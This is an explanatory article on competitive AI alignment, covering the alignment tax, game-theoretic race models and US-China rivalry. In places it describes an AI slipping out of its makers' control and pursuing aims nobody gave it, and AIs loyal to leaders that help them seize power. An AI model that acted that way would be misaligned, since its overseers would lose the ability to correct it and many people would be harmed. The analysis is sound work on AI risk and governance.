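# Competitive AI alignment and the race to the bottom between rival countries

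## The two claims and the terms they need

Competitive AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does what its owners intend and is as capable, as cheap and as quick to develop as anything a less careful developer could build. The idea comes from technical research on AI safety, but it also matters to international politics because governments treat AI as a source of national power. A government that fears a rival may not wait for a carefully built system if it can have a carelessly built one sooner.

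Suppose that two rival states are each close to an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Each needs another twelve months with full testing, but could finish in eight by dropping most of the tests. Those four months may matter a great deal. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations, because it affects how states deter enemies and project force, what resources they can draw on, and how well they understand a changing situation. Each state can get ahead by dropping its tests if the other keeps them, and will fall behind by keeping its tests if the other drops them. So both drop them and finish in month eight, with neither ahead. Each now has a poorly tested system, when four months later both could have had well-tested ones. This is a race to the bottom,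 a contest in which each side lowers safety because the other may do so, and all end up less safe than they would like.

Researchers have suggested two ways out of the race to the bottom. One is to make safe AI so cheap and so capable that a state gains nothing by doing without it. The other is to use a safe AI to help the two states agree on restraint and hold each other to the agreement.

### Terms

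The AI in the example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The US government now uses almost the same word for something else. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A program that recommends films would seem to qualify. So when a US official in late 2026 speaks of a race for super intelligence, the phrase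 covers AI in general and need not refer to machines more capable than people.

Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, gave the definition of alignment that many later writers start from. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to please the operator, even though it was mistaken. More knowledge would make it better at its job but no more aligned. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or try to build another aligned AI and produce an unaligned one.

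An unaligned AI is not trying to do what its operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as an AI that wants a great many paperclips to exist in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

Christiano himself called his definition extremely imprecise, and two of its gaps matter for states. The first is the word "trying". Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer an AI's motives from the objective its developers trained it to meet. He draws a comparison with humans: evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. A government therefore cannot be sure that its own system is aligned just because it trained the system to behave well, and a rival government has even less evidence. The second gap is who counts as the operator. A state's AI might be aligned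 with the head of government, the general staff or the legislature, and these may want different things. It is better to speak of an AI's principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts, and to define aligned AI as AI that reliably tries to do what its principals intend.

Safe AI is aligned AI that its developers have tested well enough that using it carries little risk of a catastrophe its principals did not intend. An air-defence system that mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack while trying to protect its country is aligned but not safe. The tests in the example of the two states are meant to find such errors and to check whether the system is aligned at all. A state that skips them might still end up with an aligned AI by luck, but it would not know that the AI was aligned.

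The alignment tax is the performance, money or time an owner gives up by choosing an aligned system over an equally useful unaligned one. In the example, it is four months. A safe system is competitive when its alignment tax is so small that choosing it does not weaken its owner's position against rivals.

### Three dangers

People who warn against an AI race between states have several disasters in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

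Loss of control is the danger that an AI departs from its makers' intentions and pursues aims nobody gave it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this is more likely than not under current race conditions. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his reasons are that progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. Others put the odds far lower. This danger is distinctive because it threatens the AI's owner along with everyone else.

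Misuse is the danger that a state asks an AI to do something terrible and the AI does it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them and whether those people meant harm, and "state weaponization" is one of its six types. It points out that the technology that might one day let nations settle wars by pitting drones against drones, with no human deaths, is not far from drones that kill people in large numbers. Alignment does not protect against this, because the weapon is working as its principals intend. Misuse can also happen without a war. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay about rivalry between powers that hold advanced AI, raises the possibility that AI systems loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries would let those leaders take everything from everyone else and keep it.

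The remaining danger is a war over who gets powerful AI first, which could begin before anyone has built it. The essay *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, deploy new weapons, or destroy its rivals' ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. The figure is a guess, but a government could be afraid without believing anything so definite. If it expects to be at its rival's mercy in two years, it has a reason to fight now, while it still can. It would have that reason even if it were certain that the rival's AI was perfectly safe, because a superintelligence that faithfully serves a hostile country still threatens that country's enemies.

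Dropping tests directly raises the risk of loss of control, but it affects the risks of misuse and war less directly. An untested system might malfunction in a crisis and start a war, for example, but most of the danger from misuse and war would remain even if every state tested with great care.

### Why states differ from companies

Companies race each other too, and a company that spends a year on testing may lose its market to one that does not. But companies have a government above them. Critch and Russell use the example of food and drugs. Small amounts of lead in food slowly damage mental health, and no customer could notice the harm from any single meal. In the United States, a regulator with testing and record-keeping powers deals with the problem. The regulator's rules bind every producer, so a careful producer does not lose out to competitors by obeying them.

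AI companies still face few rules of this kind. On the day of the executive order on terminology, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on controls and audits for their most advanced models. Arnold & Porter describe its commitments as voluntary, but Congress could turn such commitments into law, and courts could then punish a company that broke them.

No legislature could do the same for the United States and China. International relations theorists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of an authority above states rather than disorder. Promises between states still have some value under anarchy, because a country that breaks a treaty can expect other countries to shun it and offer it less trade and military cooperation. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* counts this as a slight check on bad faith. The check is weakest where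 advanced AI might make it most necessary, because a state with a decisive advantage would not need other countries' goodwill and could abandon any agreement it had signed.

States have sometimes created an authority over themselves. *Freeing Thucydides* cites the American states, which handed control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up part of their sovereignty in return for enforced cooperation. But rival great powers have never trusted a world body with enough force to bind them. One country also can't solve the problem with strict rules at home. Critch and Russell observe that unless other places adopt rules similar to the data-protection laws in Europe and California, those laws may determine only where harmful algorithms operate, not whether they do. A national law on AI testing has the same limit, and if testing is slow, the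 law may also cause the country that passes it to fall behind.

### The two claims

The competitiveness claim is that states will abandon safe AI unless it is competitive. Even a government that prefers safe AI may give it up, because a rival that accepts more risk gets the stronger system sooner. The claim goes back to Christiano's writing of the late 2010s. He urged researchers to look for alignment methods that sacrifice little or no efficiency, arguing that a less cautious country might overtake one that handicapped its own AI industry out of caution.

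Taken strictly, this makes competitiveness a necessary condition for states to stay with safe AI. The hope that competitive alignment would end the race to the bottom depends on competitiveness also being sufficient, so that states stop cutting safety once doing so brings no gain. It could be necessary without being sufficient, since a state might skip a cheap test out of haste or because its leaders do not believe in the danger. Christiano also recognised an exception to the necessary condition. States could accept a safe AI that was slower or weaker if they coordinated so that none lost ground to another.

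The broker claim is that a safe and capable AI could help rival states coordinate in this way, by reaching agreements and keeping them. The AI might act as a mediator that finds a deal both sides can accept, an inspector that checks whether they comply, or a guarantor that enforces the terms. The claim comes from a short passage in which Critch and Russell suggest that AI could weaken the incentives for war by "brokering mutually agreeable peace treaties", and that technical means of sharing control over a powerful AI might prevent wars about how to use it. They called the idea a long shot and thought any given attempt was unlikely to succeed, but that the possible benefit was large enough to make it worth exploring.

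Later proposals go further. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that follow their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty, so that a state could bind itself through the design of its own AI agents. *Freeing Thucydides* goes further still, describing AI systems that would hold weapons and enforce a settlement between the great powers indefinitely.

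Both claims concern a state's decision whether to drop its tests. With competitive safe AI, dropping them would no longer gain the state the four months it hopes for, so a treaty on testing would be unnecessary. An AI broker would leave that gain in place and try to make possible a treaty under which both states give it up.

Either claim can hold without the other. If researchers eliminated the alignment tax but governments never came to trust an AI near a negotiation, states could still build safe systems without an agreement. If the tax stayed high, the most powerful safe AI might always lag a year behind the most powerful unsafe one. But a broker does not have to be the most powerful AI in the world, and a less powerful system that both governments trusted might still help them draw up and police a treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* allows that AI of roughly human ability could be enough for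 this if there were a great deal of it and its character were very good, though the paper is uncertain how high the bar is. If both claims are false, governments could still use ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until around 2040, which human negotiators could in principle reach without an AI broker.

The claims also differ in how many dangers they address. Competitive alignment is meant to prevent loss of control and does little about misuse or war. A treaty could deal with all three, for instance by limiting weapons or by giving both states a share in the control of the strongest systems. But it would require more trust, because two hostile governments would have to trust the same broker, or at least trust each other's AIs to keep to the terms. Competitive alignment only requires each government to trust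 its own AI.

In practice, progress on one claim would help the other. A lower alignment tax makes a broker's task easier even if it never reaches zero, because a treaty that requires each state to give up a twentieth of its AI's performance offers less reward for cheating than one that requires half. Both claims also assume that somebody can build an aligned AI at all. If nobody can, there is no safe system to make competitive or to use as a broker, and states that wanted to avoid loss of control would have to agree to stop development and police that agreement without an AI broker.

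Both claims also assume that rivalry gives states a reason to cut safety. This holds in the example of the two states only because each is assumed to value a four-month lead more than it fears a poorly tested AGI. A government that expected an untested AGI to turn against its makers would keep its safety tests whatever its rival did.

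## How competition can drive safety down

A state may drop its safety tests because it wants to get ahead of a rival, or only because it fears the rival will drop its own. Either motive can produce a race to the bottom, but the remedies differ, as two simple games from game theory show.

### Two games

In both games, states A and B each decide whether to test an AI fully or skip the tests, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how much each state likes the result, with A's number first.

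| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Test | Skip | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Skip | Test | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Skip | Skip | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by skipping the tests, whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 2, although both could have had 3 by testing. Trust would not help, because even if A were certain that B would test, A would still skip to get 4 instead of 3.

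A penalty would help. Suppose an authority takes 1.5 from the payoff of any state that skips its tests. Skipping is then worth 2.5 if the rival tests and 0.5 if the rival skips. Testing is still worth 3 and 1 in those cases, so both states test. But as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, such regulation is hard to achieve outside a sovereign state.

The trust dilemma has the same payoffs with the 3 and the 4 swapped, so each state now likes it best when both test. A government might have these preferences if it feared its own untested AI more than it valued getting ahead. A's best choice is now to do whatever B does, so its decision depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Testing is better when p is above one half. A will therefore test if it has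 enough evidence that B is testing, and neither state has to punish the other.

The more A stands to lose by testing alone, the more evidence it needs that B will test too. If testing alone would leave A at B's mercy, so that the outcome is worth −3 to A rather than 1, A will test only if it is more than five-sixths sure that B will. Two states that both want restraint can therefore still race if they aren't sure enough of each other.

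The heads of two AI companies have described preferences that fit the trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 who asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In a pure trust dilemma, the agreement would not have to be enforceable as long as each side could see that the other was keeping it. Governments may not share these preferences, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

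### A race between unequal teams

In a real race, competitors can cut safety by a little or a lot, and one of them is usually ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features, and many later models build on it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

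Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − D to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI would work. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − e from that success, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when

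s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would not cut its own safety and overtake. That level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and reason, but omit the intermediate algebra.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could overtake by choosing safety of just under 0.1, but that would be worth just under 0.1 to it, and staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.4, the runner-up could win with just under 0.3 and would prefer that to the 0.2 it would get by staying behind.

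The formula gives the best case. If the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions, the leader must lower its safety to s = D to stay ahead, and neither team can then gain by changing only its own choice. In the example, the leader's safety could end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. When enmity (e) is 1, the leader in the example can choose a safety level of only 0.1 without losing the race. When e is 0.1, it can choose full safety, because a runner-up that hardly minds losing will not risk a disaster to win. Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams racing alone.

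### What a smaller alignment tax would do

Full safety costs every team one unit of score in this model. The paper has no separate term for an alignment tax, but it is easy to add one. Let t be the score a team loses by going from no precautions to full precautions, so that its score is c − t × s. A runner-up that is behind by D now has to go below the leader's safety by D/t to overtake. The indifference condition becomes s − D/t = s(1 − e), and the leader's safety is

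s = D/(t × e), again with a maximum of 1.

The table applies this to two teams with an enmity of 0.5. The last column averages over all possible leads instead of assuming a fixed one, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Tax t | Leader's safety at D = 0.1 | Chance of disaster at D = 0.1 | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 42% |
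| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 10% |

The averages come from the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for public capabilities. In that formula, halving the tax has the same effect as doubling μ, the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) similarly explains that when μ is higher, a firm gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change μ much, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, which is what researchers on competitive alignment are trying to do.

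The model also applies to the two states from the earlier example, whose tax is four months. With enmity of 0.5, a state two months ahead could do full testing and a state one month ahead could do half. But neither state in the example was ahead, and when D = 0 the formula gives no safety for any tax above zero.

Suppose both teams start with safety of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 wins for certain and expects 0.79. The other team then has the same reason to go to 0.78, and so on down to zero. Lowering the tax does not change this unless the tax falls to exactly zero, because any saving is enough to win a tied race.

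Exact ties are rare, however, and a small tax is dangerous only when the race is very close. At a tax of 0.02, a lead of 0.01 is enough for full safety. So the average risk in the table falls as the tax falls, even though an exact tie stays just as dangerous. Cutting the tax further from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the average risk from about 10% to about 5%.

### What racers know about each other

The result for level races depends on each team knowing that the other is close. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the chance of disaster changes with what teams know, using two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The chance is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

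A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut safety, because capabilities vary so much that a small cut would rarely decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, but the winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety if they are close in capability. Public knowledge is not always the most dangerous case, though. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 50% with no knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

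Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the danger of public knowledge comes largely from an extreme assumption in the original model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. They instead let the chance of winning rise with the margin, and called the steepness of that rise the race's decisiveness. In their model, racers that learn they are far apart compete less, while racers that learn they are close skimp on safety. They found that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, and is often safer in less decisive ones. They also found that for most settings, less decisive races are at least as safe as more decisive ones. Luck in research therefore weakens the result for closely matched racers, because skimping slightly on safety no longer guarantees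 victory.

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a losing team may have built a dangerous AI too. Emery and colleagues' other change was to give more weight to the loser's precautions. This increased the risk, partly because losers tend to be weak teams that cut corners and partly because each team relies on the other to be careful.

Emery and colleagues cite the race for the atomic bomb as an example of how uncertainty about a rival can affect safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The government put development first, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. They also mention a later account by Daniel Ellsberg, according to which the project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would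 lose the war.

This work on information is consistent with the lesson of the trust dilemma, because the two concern different kinds of information. Evidence that a rival is testing its AI can reassure a state, but evidence that the rival's AI is almost as good as the state's own may alarm it. An inspector who reports on both could therefore do some good and some harm.

### Imitation and fear of falling behind

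The racers described so far all calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online as rival companies, and in every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money.

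A winner could still lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the proportion of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

The results did not support the main preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe as often as players facing 60%, and players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation.

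The rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win, and even in the 90% group that move carried only a 10% risk. So the maximum risk mattered much less to a player who wanted a slight edge than to one who played Unsafe in every round.

The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. In one of the simpler ones, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. We would expect this from people in a trust dilemma, but the researchers warn that the association may not be causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

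The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the players' first-round choices, and it was reversed in a simpler analysis. One difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a lead is partly a sign of a reckless player. Also, a player's setback in the experiment did not harm the opponent, whereas a state that lost control of an AGI might destroy its rival as well as itself.

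The researchers then used an evolutionary model to ask which strategies would spread if players copied whoever was doing well. Some players always choose Safe, and some always choose Unsafe. Others open with Safe and then copy their opponent's last move, while a fourth type opens with Unsafe and then does the same. Earlier models of AI races, including Han's own, often left out this last type.

When success strongly affects whom people copy, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's moves, and at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy. If two players who copy each other open with the same move, they repeat it for the whole race, so their opening determines whether they stay safe. In the version of the model that best fits the experiment, success has much less effect on whom people copy, and there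 is more random change. The fit therefore matches the broad pattern of behaviour but doesn't show that people settled on any of these strategies.

### Slowing down during the race

In the models of Armstrong and Emery, each team chooses its level of safety once. A real race lasts for years, and a state that sees danger ahead could slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the race to AGI will happen despite the risk, because the fear of a rival getting there first will dominate. It contrasts this with ordinary investment theory, in which waiting becomes more valuable as the harm from a mistake grows. That theory suggests that a terrible risk should make racers patient.

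In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm's decision to keep developing depends on how large the risk is compared with the reward. In their model, two firms develop until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each month of development at the frontier carries some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. If another month would raise a firm's profits by 3% and the chance of disaster is 1%, the firm carries on whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 5%, the firm prefers to stop only if its rival stops too, as in a trust dilemma. A firm that stopped alone would face the same danger and also lose its position.

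If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the monthly risk outweighs the gain in profits. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, it is also possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Distrust can have the same effect, because both firms race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop.

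Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, given as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each step of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and each step of its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is the same however far the firm has gone past the safe limit. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

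lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because they do better when both race than when both hold back. Above the upper cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a full-speed race between them is no longer stable. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

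One of the paper's examples has a risk equivalent to 0.9, between these cutoffs. A leader that slows down and then finds that its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, but it would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. So it races if it expects its rival to race, although both firms would be better off if both held back.

In this middle range, both firms keep to the safe pace because each threatens to race if the other does. No authority has to enforce the agreement, but each firm has to find out about cheating in time. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed and a firm can race in secret for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk stays below the upper cutoff however far the firms advance, a long enough period of secrecy makes the safe pace unsustainable in the middle range. They suggest that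 outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten that period.

Faster safety research discourages racing in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A risk of 0.3, which was too low for restraint when g was 0.5, is then high enough to rule out a permanent race by both firms. The safe pace is now nearly as fast as racing, so a firm gives up little by keeping to it. This is the best theoretical support here for the hope that firms would race less if safety work slowed them down less.

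Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging on the same point. He models three AI companies during what he calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. When the companies race in the model, each uses half, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

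The figures for the race are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, then adjusted the model until racing companies chose to spend half their computing power. The model adds the comparison with the common rule and an explanation of why the gap is so large.

A company that delays by a month reduces the danger to all three companies, but it counts only a third of that benefit and becomes less likely to win the market. It accepts the delay only if waiting cuts the total hazard (the danger summed over all months) by at least 0.083, whereas a cut of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. If the prize no longer went to faster companies, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the prize stayed but each company took full account of the hazard its own work added, the chance would fall to 33%.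 Most of the danger comes from the two incentives acting together, so the share attributable to competition for the prize depends on which incentive one removes first.

Gan also asked what happens if safety research becomes a quarter more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. A race is still possible in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's after safety research improves, but the improvement speeds up Gan's companies and slows Fudenberg and Koh's firms. This may be because Gan's companies have no safe pace to settle at and cannot react to each other during the race.

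One company's restraint achieves little. If one of the three slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

Gan's results depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, companies in the model never choose to spend half their computing power on capability, however strong the competition. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though he thinks the figure for a takeoff at full speed should be higher.

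### What the models assume away

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies care about profits, and a disaster costs them only the profits they would have made. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to the United States and China, but a government has more to lose from a disaster than a company does, which should make it more cautious. It also has more to fear from a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and some governments might prefer a disaster to an enemy gaining a decisive advantage.

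Racers in these models can only change their own speed or safety. They cannot steal a rival's AI, sabotage its data centres or go to war, though states have done such things to stop rivals from getting new weapons. Each racer is also a single decision-maker, so the models leave out disagreements within a government, such as when a general staff wants to go faster than the president does.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the racers agree about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can doubt its rival's rationality, but both firms know the true risk. In practice, one government might put the chance of losing control of an AGI at one in two, while its rival puts it at one in a thousand. The cautious government could then be in a trust dilemma while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival saw evidence that the cautious government was testing its AI, it would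 learn only that it could get ahead.

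## Whether the United States and China are in such a race

The United States and China are in a race to the bottom only if both want roughly the same thing, they are close enough that either might get it first, and each lowers safety because of the other.

### What the two governments want

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan and said on an accompanying website that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump promised in a speech that day that America would win, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025). In September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

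Trump has been less exact about what is at stake. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records an interview with Ross Douthat at the White House three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. Trump said there that the winner would gain immense power and influence, and that losing would mean giving up a large source of income, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). But a country could earn that income from data centres and exports without building AGI. The Action Plan is just as broad, covering infrastructure, exports and federal agencies' use of AI.

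Chinese officials have large ambitions too. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, a date that alarmed US technology and defence circles, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In public, though, Chinese diplomats reject the language of a race. When reporters asked about the American calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The next day he said that China gives development and security equal weight and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*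 (2026). Chinese authorities had just issued a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a classification of risks and recommends countermeasures.

Foreign ministry statements are written for other countries, and China's minister of state security was blunter that same weekend in a journal under the country's internet regulator. He called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report. But he was complaining about American limits on chip sales, which a government can resent without being in a hurry to build AGI.

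Some observers think China cares less about AGI than about diffusion, the spread of AI through factories, offices and public services. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, discuss whether China wants to build the most advanced models first. Feng, who covers the White House for the US broadcaster NPR, says Chinese planning documents show that China wants to develop AI and apply it as fast as possible. She adds that a model able to destroy humanity would arguably not be in China's interest. That second point proves little, because no government would build such a model on purpose.

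The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence for diffusion. They publish many of their models for anyone to download, and they charge little to use them. In the first week of September 2026, Chinese models handled 56.7 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports in *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* that this was the nineteenth week in a row in which Chinese models were ahead of American ones. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one of these models would probably not let a company give the model away.

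But a country can pursue diffusion and AGI together, and Chinese companies have worked hard to match the most advanced American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a distillation campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. An AI needs the same skills to help build its successor, though Alibaba may only want a programming tool that sells well. WVIA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called similar accusations by US security agencies groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

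The evidence is therefore stronger that Chinese companies are chasing the frontier than that the Chinese state is racing for AGI. American policy could push the state to race. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) judged in April 2025 that Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of the Communist Party's survival. They argued that if Beijing came to believe the United States meant to use AI against the party's rule, it might cut corners on safety or build enormous data centres faster than the United States could. In a trust dilemma, a state that wrongly assumes its rival is racing can cause the rival to start.

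### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. The true gap may be larger, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap to account for this. Trump told CBS that China was about a year behind.

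The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a separate estimate based on computing power. It calculates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that distillation halves this lead to about 6.5 months, which is close to Epoch's figure. ChinaTalk warns that evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce. It suspects that China gains more than this from following, because a company a few months behind can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets.

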